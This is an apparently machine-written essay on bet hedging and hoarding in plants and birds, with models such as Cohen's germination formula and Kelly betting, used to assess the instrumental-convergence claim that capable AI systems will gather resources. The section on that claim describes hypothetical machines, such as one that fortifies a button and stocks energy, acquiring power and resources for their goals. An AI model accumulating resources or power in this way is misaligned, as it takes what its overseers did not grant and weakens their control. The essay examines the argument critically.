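# Bet hedging and resource hoarding in biology as models for uncertain agents

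## The question and the basic ideas

Bet hedging and hoarding are two ways organisms cope with an unpredictable future. A lineage that hedges its bets has fewer descendants on average, but their number varies less from one generation to the next. An animal that hoards stores resources and uses them when supplies fail. Biologists have studied both for decades using models, laboratory populations and fieldwork. Their results are also relevant to artificial intelligence, because a well-known argument holds that capable AI systems will tend to gather resources whatever their goals are. Scientists know more about how organisms handle resources than about how any other kind of agent does.

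Three cases show the range of behaviour. In the Sonoran Desert around Tucson, Arizona, winter annuals sprout after the autumn and winter rains, flower in early spring and die by May. Only their seeds survive to the next year, and some of those stay dormant even when it rains. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, followed twelve species and found that the average share of seeds germinating in a year ranged from 9% in *Evax multicaulis*, a small plant in the daisy family, to 69% in *Erodium texanum*, in the geranium family. If the rain stops and the seedlings die before they set seed, the dormant seeds can still germinate in a later year. If the season turns out well, the plant loses whatever the dormant seeds would have produced.

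Tits, the family of small birds that includes the North American chickadees, weigh 8 to 20 grams, lose heat fast and have only short days in which to feed during a northern winter. A tit can put on almost a tenth of its lean weight in a single day, but *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) reports that small birds carry surprisingly little fat compared with what they could carry. Extra fat lowers a bird's risk of starving but raises its risk of capture, because a heavier bird takes off more slowly and dodges less well when a hawk attacks. This is called the starvation-predation trade-off.

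Some tits also store food outside their bodies. A willow tit or Siberian tit may hide 50,000 or more seeds and insects in a year, each in its own place, and relies on memory to find them. Willow tits keep their body fat low while holding these large stores. Great tits and blue tits, which are close relatives of similar size, survive European winters without storing any food.

Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, distinguish insurance from bet hedging by their effects on average success. The bird's fat is insurance, because carrying somewhat more than a typical night demands raises the bird's own average chance of surviving the winter. Bet hedging lowers average success. In a good year, a desert annual with half its seeds dormant does worse than a neighbour whose seeds all came up.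 It gains only over many generations, because population growth is multiplicative and one disastrous generation can undo many good ones. Biologists therefore use the geometric mean to measure long-run growth.

A tit's hidden seeds, like its body fat, are a reserve, because they add to what one individual can draw on. Hoarding and bet hedging can each occur without the other. A lineage can hedge without storing anything, for instance by scattering its young over a wide area, and a bird can store food without lowering its average success. Dormant seeds in the desert are harder to classify because they are both a store and a hedge.

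### Fitness, reserves and risk

Fitness, in the sense most useful for these questions, is the number of descendants a type leaves per generation, counting both survival and reproduction. It multiplies across generations. In an example from Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, a type that does twice as well as the average in one generation and three times as well in the next is ahead by a factor of six. Some authors define fitness more narrowly. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, calls the raw count reproductive success and uses "fitness" only for success relative to the population's average.

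A reserve is any stock kept for later use. Examples include the fat a tit builds up by dusk and burns overnight, dormant seeds, savings, and spare computing capacity.

Holding a reserve has drawbacks, which vary with the kind of reserve. For hidden food, they are mostly theft and decay. Brodin (1993), in *Low Rate of Loss of Willow Tit Caches May Increase Adaptiveness*, put fresh seeds into 100 hiding places that willow tits had chosen and since emptied, and checked them for 126 days. About 1.3% of the seeds vanished each day, a half-life of about 60 days. Seeds hidden by the birds themselves probably vanish more slowly, because the replacement seeds were easier to spot. According to *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management*, a study of Pacific dunlins, fat makes flight take more energy and escape harder for shorebirds, and they have to expose themselves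 to predators while feeding to build it up.

A reserve of buried seeds shrinks as seeds die in the soil. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (Cuello, Gremer and colleagues, 2019) reports yearly survival rates for dormant seeds of ten desert species, ranging from 27% to 83%. Species whose seeds survive better also tend to leave more of them dormant, as one would expect if the size of a reserve depends on how much of it is lost while it is held.

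Risk also comes in two forms, shared and individual, and whether hedging helps depends on which one a type faces. A drought that kills all of a type's seedlings in the same spring is a shared risk, while a hawk that takes one tit and misses its sister is an individual one. In a large population, individual risks average out, so a type with thousands of members loses about the same share to accidents every year, but shared risks do not. Frank measures how much risk is shared by the correlation in success between two random members of a type. At a correlation of 1, all members rise and fall together, and the type's average success varies as much as any single member's. At 0.1, the variance of that average is a tenth as large, as if the type consisted of ten members with independent luck. Dormancy lowers the correlation because a drought kills the seedlings but spares the dormant seeds.

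Reserves and hedges can partly stand in for each other, and the oldest example comes from commerce. Stearns traces the biologists' way of measuring risk to a 1738 paper by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, which describes a merchant with goods worth 10,000 rubles on a ship from Amsterdam to St Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred go down on that route, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. Buying it makes the merchant poorer on average. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy it anyway if the rest of the merchant's fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, and should decline if it is larger. A big enough reserve removes the need to pay for steadiness. (Confusingly, the purchase resembles bet hedging more than it resembles what Haaland and colleagues call insurance, since it lowers the average outcome.)

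### Three kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure about its environment, its own state, or what it will later want. These call for different responses, but in a loose argument the word "uncertainty" can change meaning unnoticed.

A desert plant faces uncertainty about whether more rain will come. Cues reduce that uncertainty but don't remove it. In all twelve species that Gremer and colleagues studied, each plant tended to produce more seed in years when more seeds germinated, though the link was not always statistically significant. So the plants respond to something in the weather that helps predict how good the year will be. The prediction is poor, however, and a strategy of germinating with perfect foresight did far better in the study's simulations than the plants' actual record. When cues are this unreliable, the best response is for more seeds to germinate when the signs are good,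 but not all of them.

Uncertainty about one's own state is easier to overlook. A tit at noon cannot tell how much fat it will have by dusk, because that depends on its luck in finding food. Haaland and colleagues list such chance swings in an animal's energy as a source of uncertainty within a lifetime. A hoarder is presumably uncertain about its stores too, since it may remember thousands of hiding places without knowing how many of them thieves have emptied.

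The remaining kind concerns what someone will want later, and its classic treatment comes from economics. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who first choose a set of options and later pick one of them. Someone booking a table might prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and meat to any that serves only one of them. A person who already knew what they would order would gain nothing from the longer menu. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such choices look as if the chooser were "uncertain about future tastes". Money is useful for the same reason, since its holder can decide later what to buy.

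The biology in this field mainly concerns uncertainty about the environment, rather than about what an animal will want. A tit in January, for example, will almost certainly want calories tomorrow. The closest to an exception is an experiment with California scrub-jays, described in *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals and people represent time. Eight jays learned that one room offered breakfast in the morning and another did not. One evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them food that they could hide. Although the birds had already eaten their fill, they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other.

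On one reading, the jays were storing food for a hunger they did not yet feel. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* compares that reading with a rival explanation for similar results. Even if that reading is right, the birds were preparing for a predictable need, because they knew what they would want and where it would be missing. Kreps's case involves wants that cannot be foreseen, and evidence about animals that prepare for those is much harder to find.

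### The claim about AI

In its simplest form, the claim is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so capable agents will tend to acquire them. This is one instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the thesis. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with imaginary machines. One makes paperclips and another makes diamonds, and both need matter and energy. A machine whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible would build a fortress around the button and store energy for repairs.

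The button machine is the most interesting of these to compare with biology. Its goal uses up almost nothing, but it has a reason to accumulate resources because something might go wrong later. A tit that hides seeds in October has the same general kind of reason.

The claim covers most goals by default and allows exceptions. It also requires that gathering resources be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket, when a $400 ticket would work as well and leave more money for everything else. Similarly, extra fat would help a tit survive a cold night, but tits mostly go without it.

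An observer's uncertainty about an agent's goals is different from the agent's own uncertainty about them. Someone who comes across a powerful machine of unknown purpose can guess that it will need energy, because most purposes would require some. That guess reflects the observer's uncertainty. The machine may know exactly what its goals are, now and later, in which case Kreps's reason for keeping options open does not apply to it.

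Biology is useful here because for years there was little else to check the argument that AI systems would seek power against. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong conceptual arguments and formal proofs that some AI systems would seek power, but no public example of a system doing so because its goals had diverged from human ones. Experiments on AI agents have followed, but they go back only a few years. Biologists have mapped individual seedlings on the Tucson plots since 1982 and have ringed and weighed great tits in a wood near Oxford since 1947. Natural selection has acted on how organisms manage food and risk for far longer, since those that managed them badly left fewer descendants.

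### What a useful check would need

It is easy to find a resemblance between a squirrel and a superintelligence, but biology can test the AI claim only if it yields a prediction that could fail. "Agents facing an uncertain future sometimes build reserves" cannot fail, because "sometimes" allows for both willow tits, which hoard, and great tits, which survive the winter without hoarding. A single thrifty or idle species also cannot refute a claim about most goals. A better prediction would state a direction or an amount, such as that agents hold more when supply becomes less predictable, or that they keep adding to a reserve when holding it has no disadvantage.

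The desert work is an example of a test that a bet-hedging model could have failed. Gremer and colleagues used decades of records to calculate, for each species, the germination fraction that no rival strategy could outcompete, and compared it with the fraction observed in the field. The predicted and observed fractions had a respectable correlation of 0.65, but the observed fractions were often lower than predicted, and the researchers had to look for reasons.

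The conditions have to match as well. A finding about fat in tits depends on hawks, long nights and the fact that fat slows the bird down. Applying it to an AI system requires knowing what disadvantages holding reserves has for that system, whether others can take them, whether more reserves stop being useful beyond some amount, and whether a failure would affect one copy or every copy at once. Bernoulli's reasoning about a merchant's fortune is an encouraging precedent, because it turned out to work for lineages too, which compound as fortunes do. Even so, Stearns calls the analogy between economic and evolutionary risk suggestive, without claiming it is exact, and points out for example that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, a process with only a rough counterpart in finance.

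The hardest requirement is a shared mechanism. Two agents can do the same thing for unrelated reasons, and then the behaviour of one is poor evidence about the other. In the instrumental argument, an agent works out which actions lead to its goal and acquires resources because they help it get there. It needs no separate urge to acquire them, just as airline passengers, in Arbital's comparison, need no love of buying tickets. Evolution often produced separate drives instead. Humans, for example, have curiosity as a drive of its own, whereas a pure planner would calculate what a piece of information was worth. If a willow tit hides seeds because of an inherited urge, its hoard is evidence that storing food helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, but doesn't show what a planner with some other goal would do. Arbital allows that some ways of developing AI might also produce systems with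 separate drives, and animals would be a closer comparison for those systems.

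## Mathematical models of bet hedging

### Why long-run growth follows the geometric mean

Two hypothetical types of annual plant grow where good and bad years are equally likely. Type A multiplies by 3.0 in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one, while type B multiplies by 1.5 and 0.9. Type A has the higher average yearly growth factor, 1.6 against 1.2. But growth compounds, so a good year and a bad year together multiply type A by 3.0 × 0.2, or 0.6, and type B by 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35. After five good years and five bad ones, in any order, type A has shrunk to about 0.08 of its original size and type B has grown to about 4.5 times its original size.

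The geometric mean, 0.77 for A and 1.16 for B, is the yearly factor that would produce the same result if every year were alike. It matters in the long run because a population's size after n years is its starting size times n yearly factors. The logarithm of its size is therefore the logarithm of its starting size plus the sum of the logarithms of those factors. By the law of large numbers, the average of the factors' logarithms settles near its expected value over many years, and the exponential of that value is the geometric mean.

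The arithmetic mean correctly gives the average growth over all possible sequences of good and bad years, but not the growth in a typical sequence. Over ten years there are 1,024 equally likely sequences, and type A's average growth across them is 110-fold. More than half of that average comes from the single sequence of ten good years, in which type A grows 59,049-fold. Type A ends up smaller than it began in 62% of the sequences and finishes ahead of type B in only 17%.

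Biologists often approximate the geometric mean as the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012) derive this approximation in *Bet-hedging*, assuming that fluctuations are small. It is almost exact for type B. For type A it gives 0.99, which implies a roughly stable population, but the true value is 0.77, which means rapid decline. The approximation shows why variance reduces long-term growth, but it can badly understate the damage from catastrophic years.

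### How many seeds should germinate?

Biologists first used this reasoning to explain why desert annuals leave some seeds dormant. Dan Cohen's model, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), is of a plant whose seeds either germinate, with a yield that depends on conditions, or stay in the soil and gradually die off. A simple version has two kinds of year. Good years come with probability p, and each germinated seed then yields Y new seeds. In bad years it yields none. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability s. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds changes each year by one of two factors:

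- Good year: gY + (1 − g)s
- Bad year: (1 − g)s

The long-run growth rate is the expected logarithm of these factors:

p ln[gY + (1 − g)s] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − g)s]

Raising g helps in good years and hurts in bad ones. At the best value of g the two effects balance, so the slope is zero:

p(Y − s) / [s + g(Y − s)] = (1 − p) / (1 − g)

Solving for g gives the best germinating fraction:

g = (pY − s) / (Y − s)

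If pY is smaller than s, the formula turns negative and the best fraction of seeds to germinate is zero. Suppose 60% of years are good (p = 0.6), a plant yields 10 seeds in a good year (Y = 10), and 90% of dormant seeds survive (s = 0.9). The best fraction is 5.1/9.1, or 0.56. The seed population multiplies by 6.0 in good years and by about 0.40 in bad ones, and over the long run it roughly doubles every year.

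A plant that maximised its average yearly seed count would instead germinate every seed, because a germinating seed leaves 0.6 × 10 = 6 seeds on average and a dormant one leaves 0.9. Its lineage would die out in the first bad year. The chance of the lineage lasting ten years is about 0.6%, even though its expected number of descendants after ten years is about 60 million per starting seed.

As Y grows, the s terms matter less and the best fraction approaches p. Raising the yield from 10 seeds to 100 increases the best fraction only from 0.56 to 0.60, because a larger yield in good years doesn't help the lineage in years when the harvest fails.

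In this model, hedging is worthwhile only when bad years are very bad; an unpredictable environment isn't enough. If seedlings leave some seed even in bad years, dormancy increases long-term growth only when s is above the harmonic mean of the yields, which gives low values even more weight than the geometric mean does. In the example, this requires a bad-year yield below about 0.38 seeds per plant. Above that threshold, every seed should germinate, even though a bad year can still cut the population by more than half.

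Cohen's *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extends the model to plants that receive some information about the coming year. The best fraction of seeds to germinate then depends on the signal. Suppose that half of all autumns are wet, and that the chance of a good year is 80% after a wet autumn and 40% after a dry one. The formula gives a germinating fraction of 0.78 after a wet autumn and 0.34 after a dry one. Using the cue raises the long-run annual growth factor from about 2.0 to 2.2.

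### Kelly's gambler

Ten years before Cohen, Kelly (1956), a researcher at Bell Labs, solved nearly the same problem for a gambler. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* describes a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still offering even money. The wire is noisy, so some of the tips are wrong. Betting everything on every tip maximises the gambler's expected capital but guarantees eventual ruin. Kelly showed that capital grows fastest in the long run if the gambler stakes a fixed share of it on each game, equal to the chance that the tip is right minus the chance that it is wrong. If tips are right 60% of the time, that share is 20%, and the long-run growth is about 2% per bet.

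When the gambler can bet on several outcomes and the bookmaker takes no cut, the share of capital bet on each outcome should equal that outcome's probability, whatever odds the bookmaker posts. Cohen's plant follows the same rule. The best fraction of its seeds to germinate is 0.56 rather than 0.60 because dormant seeds survive good years too, so they are partly a bet on good years. Counting germinating and dormant seeds together, the plant's return in a good year is 6.0 per seed, the same as it would get by staking 60% of its seeds at ten for one. According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020), most models of bet hedging now build on Kelly's.

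Kelly did not assume a cautious gambler, although his rule looks cautious. The logarithm comes in only because the returns on repeated bets multiply. Bernoulli, by contrast, used the geometric mean because a ruble matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. His merchant buys insurance for this reason, and it can apply even to a single voyage. Stearns notes that Bernoulli also recommended dividing goods at risk into several portions, which is close to diversified hedging.

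Kelly described a case in which the argument fails. A gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. The winnings then add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest average return. The case for accepting a lower average therefore depends on compounding, which unpredictability alone doesn't guarantee.

### Conservative and diversified hedging

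A lineage can steady its growth by producing only offspring that avoid risk, or by producing offspring that differ from one another. Starrfelt and Kokko compare the two strategies with an example in which wet and dry years are equally likely. One genotype specialises in dry years and another in wet years. A third produces only generalists, which do fairly well in both. The fourth makes 44% of its offspring dry-year specialists and 56% wet-year specialists, whatever the weather.

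| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry specialist | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist (conservative hedger) | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixed offspring (diversified hedger) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest average of the four, yet it would replace either specialist. The mixed genotype would replace all the others. (The figures are on a relative scale, so values below 1 don't mean that the population is shrinking.)

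Conservative hedging steadies a genotype's success by reducing the variance in individual success, while diversified hedging does so by reducing the correlation between members of the genotype, which is Frank's measure of shared risk. In the example, an individual of the mixed genotype faces slightly more variance than a wet specialist does (0.042 against 0.040). But the correlation between individuals falls from 1 to about 0.01, because in any year one kind of offspring does well while the other does badly. Starrfelt and Kokko treat the two forms as ends of a continuum, since a strategy can lower both quantities at once.

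Biologists disagree about whether a bet hedger must have lower arithmetic mean fitness. Yasui (2022), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered*, considers this requirement too strict. In one example, a genotype with fitness 9, 9 and 7 over three generations counts as a hedger against one with 10, 15 and 1, because its arithmetic mean is lower and its geometric mean is higher. If the 7 becomes a 9, its arithmetic mean is also higher, so it no longer counts as a hedger, although the strategy has hardly changed. Yasui would define bet hedging as any strategy that raises geometric mean fitness under unpredictable change, which would make it "a universal law of biology".

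His example shows how easily the cost can fail to appear in field data. But the stricter definition is more useful, because a type that does better on average needs no special explanation for its success. Starrfelt and Kokko make this point about a frog whose females spread their eggs over several nests with several mates. Those females had more surviving offspring on average, so bet hedging was hardly needed to explain the behavior.

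### When risks average out

In the examples so far, a bad year affects every member of the lineage. In the 1970s, the population geneticist John Gillespie analyzed the case where luck differs between individuals in the same generation. If average fitness is close to 1, variance between generations lowers a type's long-term prospects by half that variance, however large the population. Variance within a generation lowers them by the variance divided by the population size, so in a population of 1,000, variance between generations does 500 times as much harm as the same amount of variance within a generation.

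Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, combined the two results in one formula. If m is the average number of offspring, v the variance in that number across individuals and years, r the correlation between two individuals of the same type in the same generation, and N the population size, then long-term fitness is approximately:

m − rv/2 − (1 − r)v/N

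The correlation r determines where a population falls between Gillespie's two cases. Schreiber applied the formula to a wet-and-dry example much like the one above. The wet specialist beat the diversified genotype at every population size when each individual had its own independent chance of a wet or dry life, but the diversified genotype won in a large population when all individuals experienced the same weather. With 500 individuals, the advantage shifted to the diversified genotype when the correlation in the conditions that individuals experienced reached about 0.4.

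This undercuts the most familiar image of bet hedging, not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Starrfelt and Kokko consider a mother who lays two eggs, either in one nest or in two, where each nest has an independent 50% chance of flooding. Both choices give one survivor on average, but using two nests halves the variance. In a population of 1,000, that reduction is worth only 0.0005 of an offspring under Gillespie's formula, because the genotype's risk is already spread across hundreds of mothers. If building the second nest reduces a mother's expected offspring by more than that, one nest is better. A second nest also wouldn't help if a flood destroyed every nest in the valley, but putting some of the nests on higher ground would.

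*Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) tested the limits of this logic by simulating populations of up to 5,000 individuals over 2,000 seasons. Each individual carried a gene that set its chance of choosing a risky option over a safe one. The safe option always yielded 1.8. The risky one yielded 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, which gives an average of 2.0 but a geometric mean of only 0.87. The simulations differed in how strongly the risky option's outcomes were correlated across individuals, which ecologists call the grain of the environment. In a coarse-grained environment all individuals experience the same conditions at once, while in a fine-grained one conditions differ between individuals.

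When individuals' luck was independent or only weakly correlated, the risky gene took over, even when individuals chose only once in their lives, so that half of the population left almost no offspring in each generation. When everyone shared the same luck, the safe option won with one or two choices per lifetime, and the two options were about even with five. With ten choices, the populations ended up taking the risky option nearly all the time at every level of correlation. Payoffs within a lifetime add up, so with enough independent draws the good and bad ones largely cancel before reproduction multiplies the result.

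In a second version of the model, individuals had an energy level, and those running low could gamble on a variable food patch. Safe behaviour evolved only if each individual made just one or two choices and both energy levels and foraging luck were strongly correlated among individuals. Haaland and colleagues conclude that bet hedging probably has little to do with everyday choices about where to feed and is more likely to shape decisions an animal makes only a few times, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay.

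Hoarding is hard to classify as either bet hedging or ordinary insurance. Tal and Tran mention squirrels that store nuts before a winter of unknown length as a potential case of bet hedging. A squirrel picks up nuts thousands of times, but it relies on all of its stores in the same winter, and a long winter is a risk that the whole population shares. Hoarding could therefore be a hedge, but only if squirrels store more than the amount that gives them the most offspring on average.

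### The genotype as the agent

In all these models the strategy belongs to a genotype, and individuals carry out parts of it. *Practical Basis of the Geometric Mean Fitness* (Okabe and Yoshimura, 2022) illustrates this with an example from earlier work on ptarmigan, a grouse that may be white or dark in winter. Snowy and snowless winters are equally likely. Birds that match the ground double in number, and birds that stand out fall to 40% of their number. A genotype that makes only white birds, or only dark ones, has a geometric mean of 0.89 and shrinks over time. If each bird's colour depends on the flip of a coin, the genotype grows by a factor of 1.2 every winter. The coin flip benefits the genotype but not the individual bird, which still has an even chance of being the wrong colour and an average success of 1.2 whichever colour it gets.

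In Cohen's model, a dormant seed leaves 0.9 seeds on average, compared with 6 if it germinates, so dormancy reduces its expected contribution by 85%. Seedlings that emerge before a drought do even worse, because they all die. A strategy that maximized only a plant's expected number of offspring would never keep some seeds dormant.

At the best mix, a dormant seed has fewer expected descendants than a germinating one but the same expected share of the next generation. Few seeds remain after a bad year, so each survivor makes up a larger part of the lineage. An equation in Tal and Tran's appendix implies that this equality holds for every role, and in the example the expected share is exactly 1 for both germinating and dormant seeds. It is therefore misleading to describe the dormant seeds as sacrificing themselves for the rest.

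The reasons that bet hedging benefits a genotype therefore don't automatically apply to an individual deciding for itself. An individual has a reason to accept a lower average payoff if its own gains compound, as the gambler's do, or if it cares about a whole group that can fail together. The question of failing together also arises for many copies of one AI model. If neither condition holds, an individual's caution needs another explanation, such as the insurance value of a reserve.

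### Short horizons and small populations

The geometric mean describes what almost certainly happens in the long run, which may take many years to arrive. Type A from the opening example beats type B in half of all single years and in 17% of ten-year runs, and its chance of winning falls to roughly one in ten thousand only after about a century. Stearns warns that when disasters are rare, risk-prone types may outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations. Kelly conceded that if the betting stops after a set number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against being rich.

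Okabe and Yoshimura estimated when average growth across a limited number of separate histories, all with the same odds, shifts from the arithmetic mean towards the geometric mean. At first, a few lucky histories keep the average growing at the arithmetic mean. Later, keeping up that rate would take such improbable luck that none of the histories is likely to have had it, and average growth falls towards the geometric mean. For a population that multiplies by 1.7 or 0.5 with equal probability, the shift among 1,000 histories comes at around 26 generations. Their formula gives about five generations for type A, because larger fluctuations make the shift happen sooner.

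Tal and Tran modelled short horizons as a contest between two lineages. Both live through the same weather for a fixed number of generations, and a lineage wins by ending up larger without having fallen below an extinction threshold. The model randomises their starting sizes to stop either from winning by tiny margins. Without the threshold, Kelly's strategy is the equilibrium for any number of generations, meaning that neither lineage can improve its chances by abandoning it alone. This supports the strategy more strongly than the usual argument, which assumes infinite time. However, another strategy may have better odds against a rival that doesn't use Kelly's.

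The equilibrium also persisted when the threshold was low and rarely caused deaths. With higher thresholds, it could shift away from Kelly's strategy, split into several equilibria or disappear. Gamblers who use Kelly's system can also suffer severe losses along the way, and many bet only a fraction of what it recommends.

*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates the evolution of strategies that trade off growth and safety. The population's environment switches at random between favourable and harsh conditions. Some individuals multiply fast in favourable conditions and die fast in harsh ones, while others do both slowly. Each parent passes on a strategy, which is the probability that an offspring will be the fast kind, and mutations occasionally change it. When the population dies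 out, the simulation starts again.

Growth was highest when about 80% of offspring were fast, and extinction was rarest when almost none were. Populations with a ceiling of 100 individuals evolved a mix between those two values, which gave slower growth but a lower risk of extinction than the growth-maximising mix. As the ceiling rose, the evolved mix approached the one that maximised growth. A second set of conditions gave the same pattern, though populations had to be considerably larger before the evolved mix came close to maximising growth. The proposed explanation is that a harsh spell has to last longer to wipe out a larger population, so extinction quickly becomes rare as size increases, while differences in growth matter more in the competition between strategies. These results come from simulations with two kinds of individual and two environments, and one proposed test of the predictions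 uses bacteria.

The 2026 model's result seems to contradict Schreiber's, in which diversified hedging needs a higher correlation to succeed in a small population than in a large one, but the two models make different assumptions about extinction. Schreiber's population always refills to the same size, so it can't go extinct, and his formula only determines which genotype replaces the other. In the 2026 model the whole population can die out, and a few bad spells are enough to wipe out a small one. Whether small population size favours caution therefore depends on whether the population is sure to recover after a bad year.

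## Models of how much body fat to carry

Bet hedging concerns the growth of a lineage over many generations. Models of body fat are narrower and calculate how much fat one animal should carry to have the best chance of surviving the winter. Daily chances of survival multiply, as growth does across generations, because an animal has to live through each day to reach the next. But if conditions stay the same, the amount of fat that minimises the daily risk of death also maximises the chance of surviving any number of days. These models can therefore do without the geometric mean and add up the risks of death from each cause.

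### The starvation-predation trade-off

In *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, Lima (1986) simulated a small bird whose food sometimes disappears because of snow, ice or wind. Fat keeps the bird alive until the food returns. But it also makes escape harder and makes the bird burn more energy, so the bird spends more time feeding where predators can reach it. Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski (2001) treat the effect on escape as less certain than the effect on feeding time. The best weight minimizes the total risk of death over the winter. Lima found that this weight rises when food disappears more often or conditions are harsher, and falls when predators are more dangerous or the weather is warmer. This tradeoff explains why wintering birds stay well below the weight they could reach.

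Four years later, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston analysed the time and energy budget of a 19-gram songbird, again looking for the reserve that minimises total deaths from starvation and predation. They showed that in a range of models the chance of starving falls roughly exponentially as reserves grow. Each extra gram removes about the same fraction of the remaining risk, so the first gram prevents far more deaths than the fifth. At the best reserve, predators kill many more birds than starvation does.

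Lima's model predicts that birds should carry more fat when food is plentiful, but McNamara and Houston's predicts that they should carry more when food is poor or hard to find. In *Fatness and fitness*, Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016) attribute the difference to the details of the food supply. Plentiful food lets a bird keep up its weight with less time in the open, which favours carrying more fat, but it can also make hungry spells rarer, which makes fat less useful. Either effect can be stronger, even within one model. In *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, a 10% increase in the rate at which birds gain energy lowers the best reserve by about 0.2 grams, but a 20% increase raises it slightly again. It is therefore safer to say that reserves should rise with the risk of interruptions than that they should rise when food is scarce.

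### A simple reserve equation

Most of these results follow from one equation. Suppose an animal's risk of dying on a given day is

F exp(−R/k) + a + bR

where R is its reserve in grams of fat. F is the daily rate at which something interrupts its feeding, and k is the fat it burns during an average interruption. The other two terms are predation: a is the risk to an animal with no fat at all, and b is the extra risk that each gram adds.

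If an interruption is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted, the chance that it outlasts the animal's reserve is exactly exp(−R/k). *The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off* (McNamara, Higginson and Verhulst, 2015) gives a fuller model of the same form, in which mortality is the rate of interruptions times the chance that one outlasts the reserves, plus predation while foraging. Its standard example is a bird of about 45 grams that loses access to food about once every ten days, with only one interruption in 26 lasting more than a day. The model assumes that a survivor regains its best weight before the next interruption. The simple equation needs the same assumption, and it also simplifies predation to a straight line.

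Total risk is lowest where the starvation risk removed by a little more fat equals the predation risk it adds:

(F/k) exp(−R/k) = b

Solving for R gives the best reserve:

R* = k ln(F/(bk))

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose interruptions come once every 50 days on average (F = 0.02), an average one uses up a gram of fat (k = 1), and each gram carried adds 0.05 percentage points to the daily risk of predation (b = 0.0005). The best reserve is then ln 40, or 3.7 grams. Doubling the frequency of interruptions raises it to 4.4 grams, and doubling their length raises it to 6.0. Doubling the predation risk added by each gram lowers it to 3.0.

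Length matters more than frequency here because each gram of fat covers a smaller part of a longer interruption. Doubling both the frequency and the length of interruptions raises the best reserve by 3.7 grams, to 7.4 grams, while the increases from doubling each alone add up to only 3.0 grams. McNamara and Houston also found that when the environment deteriorates in more than one way at once, the best reserve rises by more than the sum of the separate effects.

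However, longer interruptions increase the best reserve only while that reserve covers more than one average interruption. With F and b as above, the best reserve peaks at 14.7 grams, when an average interruption also uses 14.7 grams, and then declines to zero as k reaches 40. No small bird could carry such loads, but the reason for the decline is general. When shortages are long enough, a little more fat rarely saves an animal from starving, so it does better to carry less and avoid predators.

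McNamara and colleagues found a similar reversal when they varied the temperature. Cold makes an animal burn more energy during each interruption, which is a reason to carry more fat. But it also makes the animal forage for longer, so each gram of fat requires more exposure to predators. If interruptions follow the exponential pattern and it is too cold for activity alone to keep the animal warm, further cold raises the best reserve only for animals that can already outlast twice the average interruption. Animals with smaller reserves should become leaner.

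### Why few animals starve

At the optimum, the daily risk of starving is exactly bk, or 0.05% in the example. The daily predation risk due to fat is bR*, or 0.18%, which is larger because the reserve covers 3.7 average interruptions. With a baseline predation risk of 0.2% a day, also an invented figure, about 65 of 100 birds would survive a 100-day winter, 31 would be killed by predators and 4 would starve. Starvation kills more birds than predation if the baseline is negligible and the best reserve covers less than one average interruption.

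The frequency of interruptions, F, does not appear in bk, so animals should starve no more often if interruptions become twice as common. They should carry more fat, and more of them should die from predation. Few deaths from hunger are therefore poor evidence that hunger had little influence on how much fat animals carry. Higginson and colleagues make this point against the argument that historical famines killed too few people to have shaped human fat storage. In their model, starvation was rare, but the risk of it strongly affected the best amount of fat to carry.

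Longer interruptions increase starvation. Doubling k in the example raises the best reserve from 3.7 to 6.0 grams and doubles the risk of starving, so the fatter population loses more birds to hunger. *Theoretical models of adaptive energy management in small wintering birds* (2007), a review, lists this positive link between fat and starvation among the predictions that biologists could hardly have made without models. An observer comparing the two populations might easily conclude, wrongly, that fat does not protect birds from starving.

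### When reserves cost nothing, or too much

If b is zero, extra fat always lowers the risk of death, so the equation has no finite optimum. But the benefit of each extra gram shrinks very quickly. With 10 grams of fat, the bird in the example would starve about once in 3,000 years, and nearly any other use of its time would be worth more than gaining an eleventh gram.

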